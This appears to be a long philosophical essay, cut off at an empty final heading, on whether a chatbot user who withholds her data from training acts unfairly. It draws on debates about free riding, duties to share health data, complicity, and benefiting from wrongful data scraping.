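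Cullity's principle is harder for Mara to escape because it doesn't require cooperation. It covers any scheme that benefits a person and makes requirements of her. If she doesn't meet them, she acts unfairly, provided that:

- she gains overall from people's taking part in the scheme;
- practically everyone would not be worse off if people also treated as binding the other requirements that fairness would then make binding;
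- she isn't raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

But the chatbot company doesn't require Mara's data, and she withholds it using a setting the company provides. Unlike the tram passenger, who breaks a rule that the others keep, she follows the same rules as everyone else.

A critic could answer that the company ought to require users to contribute data, even if its settings let them refuse. That requirement might fail Cullity's second condition. If using a chatbot created a duty to supply personal data for it, using a search engine, a map or a spellchecker would create the same duty, since people's data improved all of them. Someone who used thirty such products would owe data to thirty companies. This would plausibly leave nearly everyone worse off, though nobody has measured it.

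Mara also has a moral objection to the scheme, on her father's behalf. Cullity says that someone who has taken a holiday through a time-share scheme can't then refuse to pay because the scheme overcharges other members. By the same reasoning, Mara's objection wouldn't excuse her from paying the chatbot's subscription fee, if it has one, but data isn't part of the price.

Other people also bore a burden when models were trained on their data. Many writers lost little time, since they would have posted anyway, but they lost control over their words, and some also took on a risk to their privacy. Suppose a landlord orders half his tenants to scrub the stairs, and a tenant he overlooked walks on clean stairs every day. She might owe the others her support against the landlord, or an hour of scrubbing if it would shorten their work. But it would be strange to say that she must volunteer for his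 orders even if that didn't reduce the others' work.

Adding Mara's data wouldn't relieve the other contributors of anything either. *Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* (Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues, 2018) cites an argument that a duty not to free ride applies only if contributing would relieve the people who contribute now. Cullity would disagree, since he thinks a fare-dodger acts unfairly even if her paying wouldn't lower anyone's fare. But he thinks this is unfair because she makes an exception of herself among people who pay willingly, and the people whose posts developers scraped didn't contribute willingly.

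Some chatbot users knowingly leave the training setting on because they want the model to improve. Mara benefits from their chats, and they run a small risk that she avoids. If the company asked everyone for a few harmless conversations and most users agreed, fairness would give her some reason to join in or do something comparable. The fairness objection is therefore stronger against her refusal to share chats than against her refusal to share forum posts.

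### A game with a million players

Economists use public goods games to study situations in which everyone gains if all contribute but each person does better by holding back. Suppose a million people use a chatbot. A user who contributes data loses 1 unit of value, mostly in privacy, and improves the chatbot by an amount worth 0.00001 units to each user. If $k$ other people contribute, a user named Mara gets $0.00001k$ by withholding and $0.00001(k+1)-1$ by contributing.

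| | Mara contributes | Mara withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else contributes | 9 | 9.99999 |
| Nobody else contributes | −0.99999 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, she is better off by 0.99999 if she withholds her data. But if she contributes, she gives up 1 and the users together gain 10. If everyone follows their own interest, each gets 0, whereas each would get 9 if everyone contributed.

The game describes chats better than scraped posts, which developers collected without waiting for anyone to contribute them. It also assumes that the millionth contribution is as useful as the first, although extra text usually helps a model less as its training data grows. Suppose the first 100,000 contributions give each user a benefit of 9.5 and the other 900,000 add only 0.5. Each later contribution still lowers the contributor's payoff by 1, but it adds only about 0.56 to the benefit of all users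 combined. If everyone contributes, each user still ends up with 9. If only 100,000 do, the contributors get 8.5 and the rest get 9.5, an average of 9.4.

So a duty on everybody to contribute would now waste privacy. Leaving 100,000 people to bear the whole loss of privacy would still be unfair, but payments can fix that. If every user pays 0.1 into a fund and each contributor receives 1 from it, everyone ends up with 9.4. Mara could then do her full share by paying into the fund, without handing over any data. The exception is data that remains valuable however much the developer has, such as one of the few first-hand accounts of a rare illness.

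### The vaccination comparison

The philosopher John Danaher (2019), in *A Moral Duty to Share Data?*, describes what he calls the data free-rider problem. If AI needs data from masses of people, one person's contribution is negligible. Since sharing also has some moral downside, it seems both rational and permissible for each person to refuse. Vaccination raises the same problem, because stopping a disease from spreading usually takes a vaccination rate of around 90 to 95%, and one person hardly changes the rate. Alberto Giubilini, Thomas Douglas and Julian Savulescu nevertheless argue that people have a duty to get vaccinated unless they have a medical reason not to. Danaher asks whether their three arguments also work for data.

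Their utilitarian argument starts from Parfit's case of pooled water for thirsty men. One person's water may make no difference to a shared tank, so they change the case so that each litre goes to a particular person and helps save that person's life. They think vaccination resembles this second case, because an unvaccinated person might be the one who infects somebody else. A small chance of causing a grave illness is enough to create a duty when prevention is only a small burden.

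Another argument uses Thomas Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Everyone is at some risk of infection and vaccination is a small burden for most people, so they couldn't reasonably reject a rule requiring it. The last argument, about rescue, is that a community ought to protect its members if it can do so with little sacrifice. Since this protection requires nearly everyone to take part, the fairest way to share the burden is to ask everyone who can safely take part to do so.

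Danaher finds that all three arguments require a large collective benefit and a small burden on each contributor. The utilitarian argument also depends on there being a small chance that one person's refusal will seriously harm someone.

In 2019 Danaher doubted the first condition because he knew of no proven benefit from AI comparable to that of vaccines. That doubt is out of date, but he also pointed out that the benefit has to depend on mass data collection. A useful chatbot doesn't seem to depend on Mara's data or on that of most other people who refuse. As Danaher says, the second condition holds for only some data. Sharing a chat about pasta would burden Mara very little, unlike sharing one about her father's diagnosis.

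The third condition is mostly not met. Danaher knew of no case in which withholding data put someone else at serious risk. There could be some, for example if a patient had one of three known reactions to a drug and told nobody. But an unvaccinated person can infect someone who would otherwise have stayed well, whereas if Mara withholds a post, other users only miss a bit of help she might have given.

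The rescue argument also fails to show that everyone has a duty to contribute data. Measles may spread if 10% of a town refuses the vaccine, but opt-outs on that scale have so far barely affected small models, so developers can rely on volunteers and people they pay.

### The argument over health records

The most detailed case for a duty to share data concerns patients' medical records. Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Barbara Sahakian argue that you ought to help someone when doing so benefits them greatly and burdens you little. They estimate that a given person's record has about a 0.02% chance each year of being exposed by a breach at a US healthcare provider. They worry that asking for consent would bias research results. They conclude that ethics committees should normally allow low-risk research on records without consent.

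Ballantyne and Schaefer (2018), in *Consent and the Ethical Duty to Participate in Health Data Research*, also defend a duty that committees could enforce, but in exchange they want a stricter test of public benefit. Researchers would have to be free to publish their results, and nobody could patent them. A committee would also consider whether a study helps groups that earlier research neglected and whether the researchers involved patients.

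Ploug's *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (2020) replies that Porsdam Mann and his colleagues apply the duty of rescue too broadly. You must pull a drowning child out of a pond, but you have no duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily swimming there, even if it would cost you little and delight her. Ploug argues that contributing health records isn't a rescue, because much research confirms what doctors already know or finds nothing, and a good result may take years to reach patients, if it ever does. People can prevent harm more reliably by giving blood or donating to famine relief.

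The unicorn objection to the wording of the duty is fair, but the point about alternatives is weaker, because someone who gives blood can also share her records, which takes almost no time. The harm from sharing could excuse her, and Ploug thinks it is greater than the breach figures suggest. In the studies he cites, 12 to 15% of patients had kept information from health workers because of privacy worries. Research can also stigmatise a group without leaking anybody's record. For example, a study of what obese patients cost the health system might make people more hostile to them. But one patient's refusal would hardly ever stop such a study, so if her record contributes too little to count as a rescue, it also contributes little to the stigma.

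Müller (2022), in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, applies the debate to AI and rejects three arguments for a duty. Against the argument from rescue, he says that the person who shares a record isn't the one who later saves the patient. This proves little by itself, because blood donors also help save patients without treating them. But most people regard giving blood as admirable rather than strictly required, so the comparison hardly supports a strict duty to share records.

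Defenders of a duty have compared the 0.02% yearly chance of a breach with the roughly 0.7% chance of being injured in US traffic in 2009. Müller objects that an average doesn't show who is most at risk or how bad the harm would be. The chance of a breach also adds up to about 1.2% over sixty years. Müller accepts that a duty might exist for a few projects. They would have to make re-identifying patients improbable, collect only necessary data, be likely to benefit rich and poor alike, and not reuse the data for other purposes without consent.

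The last argument is that public health systems pay to create medical records, so perhaps the public owns them and may use them as it uses taxes. Müller answers that patients also help to produce the records, and that the same reasoning would let Google claim any health data it had paid to collect. Ploug adds that tax money contains no information about the taxpayer and can be spent on anything. A medical record is about one person and is used for a particular purpose, so giving it comes closer to endorsing that purpose than paying tax does.

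Both critics think patients should consider the needs of others. Ploug calls the duty imperfect, meaning that people should do something to help but may choose what. Müller speaks of a civic responsibility, which in a pandemic might lead someone to share her records with a project that tracks infections but refuse one she thinks is dangerous. The argument from helping others doesn't seem to establish a stronger duty than this, except perhaps in emergencies.

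Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a case closer to Mara's posts. From 2013 Chicago's health department searched Twitter for messages about food poisoning and invited some of the writers to file a report. It then inspected the restaurants and found violations in at least 40% of these inspections. Mittelstadt and colleagues think people may have a duty to let researchers use existing data for such purposes if the danger is immediate, the benefit plausible and the risk to them minimal. They think a duty to create new data, such as by filling in the report, is harder to justify. They also say commercial interests aren't enough to justify either duty.

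### What would a chatbot user owe, and to whom?

The case for a duty to contribute data is weaker for commercial chatbots than for medical research. A company that keeps its model private and sells access to it would fail Ballantyne and Schaefer's test of public benefit, or a similar test. Its product also has no single purpose. For *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops with patients, doctors and developers. They stress that anyone who reuses patient records should clearly define the purpose.

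Many people object specifically to sharing data with companies. *Patient data for commercial companies?* (Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues, 2023) cites a German survey in which 97% of people supported letting academic researchers use their medical data, but only 17% supported letting companies do so. In Australian and British surveys, 50 to 60% supported sharing with companies. Among the British respondents who wouldn't share with companies, 44% had agreed earlier in the survey that companies should do the research if nobody else would. These respondents wanted the research done, but without their own data, which is close to Mara's position.

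Winkler and colleagues think companies may use patients' data under certain conditions, and they doubt that patients can claim a share of the profits, because patients put little extra effort into their records and the public paid to create them. Neither reason applies to a forum post, which Mara wrote herself, without public money. If anything, the AI company owes the forum's writers something. Mara may still owe those writers something too, but giving her data to the company would be an odd way to meet that obligation.

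Even if Mara owes the other writers something for the help she gets from their work, giving her data to the company doesn't compensate them, except by slightly improving a model that some of them may use. Her subscription doesn't compensate them either, unless the company passes some of it on. A tram passenger pays the people who carry her, because the tram company spends fares on drivers and electricity. Mara's fee pays for engineers and computers, but little of it goes to the forums.

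Mara could repay the writers more directly by answering a stranger's question about night-time wandering, which would help the sort of person whose posts helped the chatbot answer hers. She could also donate towards the forum's servers, correct a Wikipedia article or support a levy on AI companies that funds such sites. None of this exposes her father. If she did none of these things, a critic could fairly suspect her of choosing whatever is convenient. But she spent years writing posts for other families, and those posts have value even though a company can't train on them.

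Even if a user's contribution had to be data, it could include only data that is hers to give. She may decide to share her own recipes and worries, but she can't meet her obligation by sharing her father's diagnosis.

Companies that want more data can also pay for it. *The Price of Ignorance* (Han, Feng and colleagues, 2026) models a mobile network that has trained an AI system on customers' data and wants to persuade them not to have it deleted. The network offers everyone a low price and gradually raises it, and each customer decides how much data to leave in at each price. In simulations, this achieved at least 99% of the benefit of a scheme based on exact knowledge of how much each customer valued privacy. Real customers may sell too cheaply if other people's data already reveals a lot about them. Still, a company that can buy the data it needs has little reason to tell people they have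 a duty to give it away.

### Access only for contributors

A company could instead offer its chatbot only to people who let it train on their chats. Contributing data would then be a stated condition of use. If Mara used a false account to use the chatbot without contributing data, she would be much more like the passenger without a ticket. This does not settle whether companies should set such a condition.

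Israel has a similar rule for organ donation. Under a 2008 law, people who registered as donors at least three years before joining the waiting list get priority over similar patients who didn't, although the most urgent cases still come first. The rule seems fair to many people because everyone is asked to offer the same thing they may one day need. It doesn't penalise children or people whose disabilities prevent them from registering.

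A kidney can go to only one patient, so someone has to choose who gets it, and past willingness to donate is one possible reason for the choice. Refusing Mara an account wouldn't give anyone else access to a chatbot, except perhaps when the servers are overloaded, so the only point of excluding her would be to make people contribute. Registering as an organ donor also reveals nothing intimate and takes effect only after death, while sharing chats can expose a living person and often her relatives.

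Threats of this kind can work, at least in theory. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) models several companies that collect driving data and train a shared model on it. If everyone gets the full model regardless, only the company with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects no more than it would have on its own. It stops when more data is no longer worth the cost, and companies with higher costs have even less reason to collect more. The paper proposes giving each company a better model the more it contributes. Every company then collects more than it would have alone and receives the full model, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

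Under the version of this remedy that collects the most data, each company ends up no better off than if it had worked alone, because the extra data it has to collect uses up everything it gains from sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues accept this because the gains go to the people who ride in safer cars. But a chatbot's contributors are often its users. If a company demanded as much personal data as people would tolerate giving, their loss of privacy could cancel nearly all the benefit they got from the model they had helped to improve. The theory also treats all data as equally useful and leaves out privacy constraints.

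If people had to contribute data to use a chatbot, someone who only wanted access could contribute a hundred chats about the weather. Israel has had a similar problem with organ donation. People there can get priority for transplants by registering as donors on condition that a clergyman chosen by their family approves the donation, even though this leaves little chance that they will ever give an organ. To prevent token contributions, a chatbot company would have to check that chats were genuine and useful, which would mean looking at them more closely.

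A rule that only people who contribute data may use AI models would be hardest on those who most need privacy and have the fewest alternatives. A woman planning to leave a violent husband may need advice at night but be unable to share the conversation safely. If she clicked "agree" because she had nowhere else to turn, her consent would hardly be free. Under European law, consent is already suspect when a company makes a service depend on data uses that the service doesn't need. A discount for contributors would put less pressure on her than a ban on people who refuse, as long as she could afford the full price.

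## Is it wrong to use a model if its data was wrongly taken?

Even if Mara owes the chatbot company no data, a critic might say that she shouldn't use its chatbot. Suppose developers wronged people by scraping their data without consent. Goetze compares the developer to a thief who bakes a cake with stolen grain. Mara didn't steal the grain, but using the chatbot every day would be like eating a slice of that cake.

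Someone who uses such a model might do wrong by causing further scraping, by taking part in it even if she makes no difference, by benefiting from it, or by showing disrespect to the people it wronged. A user may avoid one of these and still do another. For example, someone who never pays for a chatbot still benefits from it.

### Does using a chatbot lead to more scraping?

If the developer copied the forum before Mara opened her account, nothing she does now can have caused the copying. But developers keep scraping for later models, and her use could encourage them, just as thieves steal more when they know that someone will buy.

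How much a user contributes to further scraping depends on how she uses the model. If she subscribes for $20 a month, she pays the company $240 a year. If the company spent 1% of its income on gathering web data (an invented figure), $2.40 of that would pay for scraping. Cancelling still might not reduce scraping, because copying pages is cheap compared with training a model, and a company with slightly less money would probably copy the same pages. A free user pays nothing and uses the company's computing power, but she adds to the user numbers it can show investors, and by default her chats may become training data. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on her own computer sends the developer neither money nor chats. Her model may contain just as much scraped data, though, so running it locally addresses only the objection that using a model causes more scraping.

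Some chats directly cause copying. If Mara asks a chatbot with web search about a neighbour, the chatbot may fetch pages about him within seconds. If that wrongs him, she has helped cause the wrong, whatever effect her subscription has.

William Bowman, a computer scientist, argues in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026) that using a generative model isn't wrong in itself, but empowering the AI industry is. He finds copyright complaints unpersuasive and thinks people should worry about the industry's power instead. Among other things, he objects that the industry replaces skilled workers with poor substitutes and takes scarce water for its data centres. He doubts that a subscription adds to its power, because investors and lenders keep the industry going and most subscriptions seem to lose money. He says the industry would be as powerful as it is now even if everyone on earth boycotted it. He thinks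 people empower it in other ways, such as by repeating its claims uncritically. He has no qualms about local models, and considers it a small bonus that his free use of commercial ones costs their makers money.

His premise about revenue is doubtful. Investors put money into AI companies because they expect people to pay for the products, so a universal boycott would deter them. A company may also want customers it loses money on, as a supermarket does when it sells milk below cost. Bowman concedes in an addendum that usage data may encourage investment, and he finds this objection "pretty compelling". It is a serious problem for him because he also thinks an act is wrong if it causes any harm, however small, so a subscription could be wrong even if it contributed almost nothing.

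Under less strict principles, Mara has a weak reason to cancel her subscription or switch to a model whose developers respect opt-outs, such as Apertus. The reason is stronger if many others would leave with her and tell the company why.

### Taking part without making a difference

So many bombers attacked Dresden in 1945 that no single crew did much to change the result. The American philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks the airmen are still accountable for it. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, adds that they should respond with regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with Germany after the war. Something would be wrong with an airman who said he didn't care because the same number would have died without him.

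Under Kutz's principle, people who intentionally participate in a wrong that others do are accountable for it. Pauer-Studer explains in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) that participating means doing your part with a shared goal in mind. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each can say, "We had a picnic." Kutz also describes Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

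Kutz's reply relies on psychology, and Pauer-Studer objects that some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would ask whether a person's account of their role is coherent, given the practice they are part of. An engineer who writes a crawler and says he only moves files would fail this test. Mara's claim that she only asks the chatbot questions seems coherent, because asking questions doesn't commit her to the company's methods. It would be odd for her to say "We trained it," but less odd for a user who leaves the training setting on because she wants a better model.

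Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to everyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. Mara knows where the data came from, but buying a product may not count as participating in how a company made it. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, imagines hundreds of criminals each sending a small donation to a villain who wants to hire an assassin. He receives far more than he needs, so no single donation makes a difference, yet every donor seems liable for the murder. Bazargan-Forward thinks people can be liable for what someone does at their behest, even if they didn't cause it. The donors paid for a killing, whereas Mara pays for answers and never asked anyone to scrape data for her. A hospital that commissioned a model trained on patients' forums would be much more like a donor.

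Other philosophers think an accomplice has to make some difference. According to the legal philosopher John Gardner, accomplices make that difference through the people who commit the wrong. *On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that is at least potentially causal. By this definition, Mara isn't complicit in scraping that ended before she subscribed, but she may be slightly complicit in what the company does next.

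Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity comes in degrees. Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives a formula from their 2013 book for how much blame an accomplice deserves:

$$\text{blame} = R \times B \times C + R \times S$$

Here $R$ is the person's responsibility, which depends on how freely and knowingly she acts, and $B$ is how bad the main wrong is. $C$ is the size of her contribution, including how close it is to the wrong and whether she could reverse it. $S$ is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Suppose Mara scores 0.9 for $R$, 0.4 for $B$, 0.01 for $C$ and 0 for $S$. Her blame is then 0.0036. If she were rather pleased that the company hadn't asked anyone, raising $S$ to 0.1, her blame would be 0.0936, 26 times as much.

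These scores are invented, but they show how much more depends on a user's attitude than on her $20. Oddly, sharing the purpose of a petty wrong adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a terrible one, because $B$ is missing from the formula's second term.

Arguments from participation may also imply that too many acts are wrong. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, De Fine Licht (2025) asks whether a university acts wrongly by letting students use generative AI, given the badly paid workers who help train it, the environmental damage and the risks to privacy. He mentions scraping only as another case the same reasoning could cover.

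De Fine Licht argues that one university has almost no effect on how companies build models, so a critic who wants it to ban chatbots has to say that it still shouldn't take part in wrongdoing. But producing the materials in its computers and servers also exploits workers and damages land. He concludes that the critic's reasoning leads to absurdity, because it would also justify banning computers, and a university could hardly function without them.

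This is a good objection to a rule that people must never take part in a wrong, but taking part might still be a reason against using a product. A university could admit that it has some reason to avoid tainted computers but keep them because it has no real alternative. It could more easily give up a particular chatbot. De Fine Licht still thinks universities should, preferably together, press AI companies to treat workers better, because the companies want them as customers and want to hire their graduates. A university could apply this to scraping by asking what a model was trained on before signing a contract.

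### Benefiting from a wrong

People can also gain from a wrong that they neither caused nor joined. Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, imagines four islanders who each need 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One secretly diverts an underground river to water her own land, but she bungles it, loses her crop and dies. The diversion also ruins one neighbour's crop and raises another's harvest from the usual 200 kilos to 400, though she knew nothing about the plan. The fourth islander harvests 700 kilos, as she does every year, because she works from dawn to dusk. The neighbour with no crop now needs 200 kilos from the others. Butt thinks it should come from the woman whose harvest doubled, even though the hardest worker has more to spare.

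He argues that innocent beneficiaries may owe victims compensation if the wrongdoer can't or won't pay it. Beneficiaries who condemn a wrong but keep what they gained from it undermine their own condemnation. But they never owe more than they gained. Suppose your neighbour pays £500 to have his drive resurfaced, but an enemy tricks the workers into resurfacing yours instead. If you would have paid only £200 for the work, you owe him at most £200.

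The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the point about condemnation. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, he argues that, by the same logic, victims who turn down repayment would undermine their own condemnation of the injustice. That implication seems wrong. If a developer offered Mara money for her posts and she declined, she wouldn't be approving of what it did. A duty to give up the benefits therefore needs another explanation.

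*Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (Barry and Wiens, 2016) compares two ways of benefiting from a wrong. If a thief gives you a stolen car, you have to return it to its owner, even though you did nothing wrong. But suppose two people meet in a café because a terrorist's bomb drove one of them inside, and they go on to start a profitable business. They have also benefited from a wrong, but they seem to owe the bomb's victims nothing special. Barry and Wiens think the difference is that keeping the car prolongs a wrongful harm, while keeping the profits doesn't.

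They describe two ways to prolong such a harm. You might hold something the victim has a claim to, like the car. Or you might benefit from a practice that violates other people's claims, and do nothing to compensate them or reform the practice. Barry and Wiens think people who buy cheap clothes from sweatshops do the second.

Mara is more like these shoppers than like someone with a stolen car. She doesn't have anyone's posts, but she gets better answers because of a practice that we are assuming violates people's claims. If developers changed their methods and fully compensated the people whose claims they violated, she could keep using the chatbot without owing those people anything.

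Barry and Wiens are stricter with people who know about the wrong when they receive the benefit. They say a man should refuse a promotion if he learns that his firm discriminated against women in awarding it, even if refusing damages his career and another man gets the job. Mara knows about the scraping every time she opens the chatbot, so perhaps she should stop. But they also think the duty is weaker when the harm is minor, and the harm to most people in the training data probably is. Mara can also compensate the people wronged or work for reform, as Barry and Wiens expect the shoppers to do.

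### What could a user give back, and to whom?

Suppose the chatbot is worth $35 a month to Mara and costs her $20, so she gains $15. If developers had used only data they had permission to use, she might have had a slightly worse chatbot, worth $30 to her at the same price, and gained $10. In that case, the scraping has brought her $5 a month, which is the most she could owe under Butt's limit. If paying for permission would have made the chatbot more expensive, she has also gained the difference in price. A hundred million users who each gave up $5 a month would raise $6 billion a year.

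The company should pay first, since it did the scraping. Authors whose books Anthropic took from pirate sites have a settlement with the company, and if that compensates them fully, users owe them nothing more for the piracy. People whose data is in Common Crawl have no such settlement, and Mara couldn't find them to pay them herself.

Duus-Otterström, in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, discusses the view that the beneficiaries of a wrong should compensate the victims of that same wrong. He contrasts it with a view he attributes to Goodin, that people should give up tainted benefits to society's general pool of resources. *Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* considers adding public money when beneficiaries can't fully compensate the victims. A levy on AI companies to support the sites they scrape would be a practical compromise.

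Paying websites would do little for Mara's father, however, because he lost his privacy. Mara and other users can help people like him without giving up their accounts. They can back rules that make developers filter out names and publish their sources, support organisations that help people get their data deleted, and avoid asking chatbots for strangers' personal details.

### Does using a model show disrespect?

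People can insult the victims of a wrong without making the wrong worse, for example by joking about it. Using data from unethical experiments raises a similar worry. During the Second World War, Nazi doctors at Dachau put prisoners in tanks of icy water to study how to treat hypothermia, and many of the prisoners died. Some scientists later cited the results.

*Indignity of Nazi data* argues that using such data implicitly endorses the research, including its methods. It calls this form of complicity "flattery", and counts failing to denounce the methods as another form. By contrast, *The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* argues that scientists may, and even ought to, benefit from past unethical research if their present research is valuable enough. It uses this argument to defend vaccines developed with cells from aborted foetuses. One complaint about these vaccines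 is that the women never gave valid consent.

A scientist who cites the experiments can partly answer the worry about endorsement by condemning them in the same article. But the results also have to be worth citing. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger concluded that the Dachau doctors had done their experiments so badly that nobody should rely on the results.

The case of Henrietta Lacks is closer to AI training. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from her tumour while treating her for cervical cancer. They didn't ask her permission, and she died later that year. The cells kept dividing in the laboratory, which no human cells had done before, and scientists used them to test the polio vaccine and in thousands of later studies. Companies sold the cells. Her family didn't learn about them until the 1970s and received nothing for decades.

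| | Dachau data | Lacks's cells | Web-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Torture and killing | Taking cells without asking | Copying personal data without asking |
| Who suffered it | Hundreds of prisoners | One woman and, later, her family | A large share of everyone online |
| Is it still happening? | No | Mostly not | Yes |
| Does use pay those responsible? | No | It can pay companies that sell the cells | Often |
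| Can users name the victims? | Rarely | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Can use expose anyone? | Hardly | Yes, relatives who share her DNA | Yes, if the model repeats personal details |
| Are there alternatives? | Yes, ethical research | Often, other cells | Some models trained on permitted data |

Scraping is far less cruel than the experiments at Dachau, so using a chatbot doesn't insult anyone in the same way. In Lacks's case, as with scraping, the main complaint is that nobody asked permission. Hardly anyone concludes that parents should have refused the polio vaccine for their children. Instead, people have asked for her family to receive recognition, money and a say. After researchers published the genome of her cells in 2013 without consulting the family, the US National Institutes of Health agreed to include relatives on the committee that reviews requests for the data. In 2023 the Lacks estate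 reached a settlement with a company that had sold products made with the cells.

The important difference from Lacks's case is that developers are still scraping data. Suppose hospitals still secretly took patients' cells and sold them to one vaccine maker, while another maker got consent and offered an equally good vaccine. Parents would have a good reason to choose the second. Likewise, Mara should prefer a model trained on permitted data if it meets her needs nearly as well. Lacks's cells were also uniquely useful at the time, unlike almost any one person's posts.

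What a user expresses also depends on who can see it. When Mara asks a model about her father's medication in private, she isn't telling anybody that scraping is fine. But if an illustrator has asked people not to imitate her work and a publisher does so anyway with an image generator, the publisher insults her in front of everyone who buys the book.

### When people can't easily refuse

Suppose Mara's employer tells her to draft letters with a chatbot. DataEthics.eu's *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* (2024) says that even people who use these products because their employers demand it are complicit, although it also calls blaming users unfair in many ways. These two claims conflict less than they seem to. In Reagle's summary of Lepora and Goodin, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but deserves no blame. In the formula, the teller's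 $R$ is zero, so both terms are zero.

Bowman says use certainly isn't wrong for people who have no choice, but he doesn't say how bad the alternative has to be. Few employees have literally no choice. An employee who would lose her job and then her home if she refused has very little, and one who would finish her letters an hour later has plenty. Someone who worries that colleagues will get ahead is somewhere in between.

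Being required to use the chatbot weakens the other complaints too. The employer pays for the subscription, so Mara's refusal might not cancel it, and colleagues who know about the rule won't take her use as approval. She may not benefit either. If the chatbot saves her an hour and her manager fills it with more letters, the employer gets most of the benefit and should bear most of any duty to repair the wrong. Mara can still keep clients' personal details out of her prompts when her work allows it, and she can ask for a different model.

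Students are in a similar position when a course requires a chatbot. De Fine Licht warns that if a university bans chatbots instead, some students will use them secretly, and the poorest may end up with tools that protect their privacy badly. He suggests that universities provide licensed tools that protect privacy well. That would protect students' own data but not the people whose data trained the model, so the university should also compare how developers got their training data. Unlike students, the staff who choose the university's software can make that comparison on its behalf, and they can't claim they were required to use the model.

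## Is it inconsistent to refuse your own data and still use the models?

Even if Mara owes the company no data and does nothing seriously wrong by using its chatbot, a critic may think her two choices are inconsistent. He might mean that she believes contradictory things, that her policy would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, or that she is a hypocrite. People often confuse these charges, but one can be true without the others. A man who never buys a round of drinks because his friends always do may have no contradictory beliefs and blame nobody, but his policy works only if his friends don't adopt it too.

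### A dilemma

The charge of contradiction can take the form of a dilemma:

1. Training on people's data without their consent is either wrong or permissible.
2. If it is wrong, Mara shouldn't use a model that developers trained that way.
3. If it is permissible, she has no reason to withhold her own data.
4. So she should either give up the chatbot or stop withholding her data.

The opening premise treats all training data alike. Mara can believe that training on a stranger's recipe wrongs nobody but that training on her father's diagnosis wrongs him. She would then have no objection to most of the chatbot's training data and still have grounds for keeping her posts out.

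Even if she does think that all training without consent is wrong, it doesn't follow that she must not use the models. That depends on matters such as whether her use encourages more scraping. Her belief may give her a reason to stop using them, but other reasons might outweigh it. Someone who thinks a railway company cheated the labourers who built its line in 1880 can still take the train. Willison (2025) has mixed feelings about promoting language models as useful "despite how they're trained", but he can consistently think the technology valuable and its training regrettable.

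The weakest premise is that Mara has no reason to refuse a permissible use. Anyone may look at a house from the street, but the owner may still draw her curtains without accusing passers-by of anything. Mara might withhold her data because she is shy, dislikes the company or wants to avoid a small risk.

Mara might even claim a right to refuse without thinking that developers wronged the people who didn't refuse. Suppose anyone may put leaflets through a letterbox unless a sign forbids it. An owner who puts up a sign is wronged if a leaflet still arrives, but her neighbours without signs are not. Mara could likewise think that developers may train on public posts until the writer objects, and then must stop. But people can object only if they know about the scraping, so to hold this view in good faith she would have to want developers to tell them about it.

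Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, describes a contradiction in belief as believing both a claim and its denial, or believing things that imply both. Mara would contradict herself if she thought nobody should use models trained without consent and also thought her own use was fine. If she thought her use was wrong but continued, her beliefs would be consistent and she would merely be failing to live up to them.

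### What reluctant contributors object to

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers. They recruited them through researchers' Slack groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums. From the interviews they built three composite types, including the "reluctant data contributor", who would withdraw her data from training if she had enough information and a real choice.

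Sabrina (all names are pseudonyms) is a volunteer moderator on a platform whose content trains language models. She wanted to keep helping her community without helping to train AI, but saw no way to do one without the other. Katie used to label images for small payments online. She stopped when a task involving photographs of border crossings made her realise that her work might serve a purpose she opposed. Falen was happy to train a model that she thought would help therapists.

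Maddie's position is closest to Mara's. She is a researcher who trains models on public datasets, and her own public blog posts have probably become training data without her having any say. She believes in individual consent but says nobody could get it from everyone in datasets of that size. She writes articles to inform the public about language models, though she admits this can feel "hollow".

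These interviews show that people refuse for different reasons, including the purpose of a system and the lack of a choice. They don't show how common each reason is, because the "reluctant contributor" category is based on only a few people and advocacy lists attract people with complaints. They also don't cover whether the reluctant contributors use chatbots.

Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, writers and programmers. Nearly all wanted companies to ask before training on their work, and all 20 wanted payment. Some didn't mind companies training on designs they had made for an employer but would be angry if a company used their personal projects. A programmer who was fairly comfortable for now said he would be much more reluctant if the tools began to threaten his job prospects. Some participants, particularly the visual artists, held the tools they used to the standard they wanted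 for their own work, preferring image generators trained on licensed or public-domain pictures, partly for ethical reasons.

Some people who object to training also give up the products. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of 15 queer artists, the median answer to how often they used generative AI was "never". The researchers recruited the artists on Reddit and Twitter and note that the people who replied tended to be sceptical of AI.

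### What if everyone refused?

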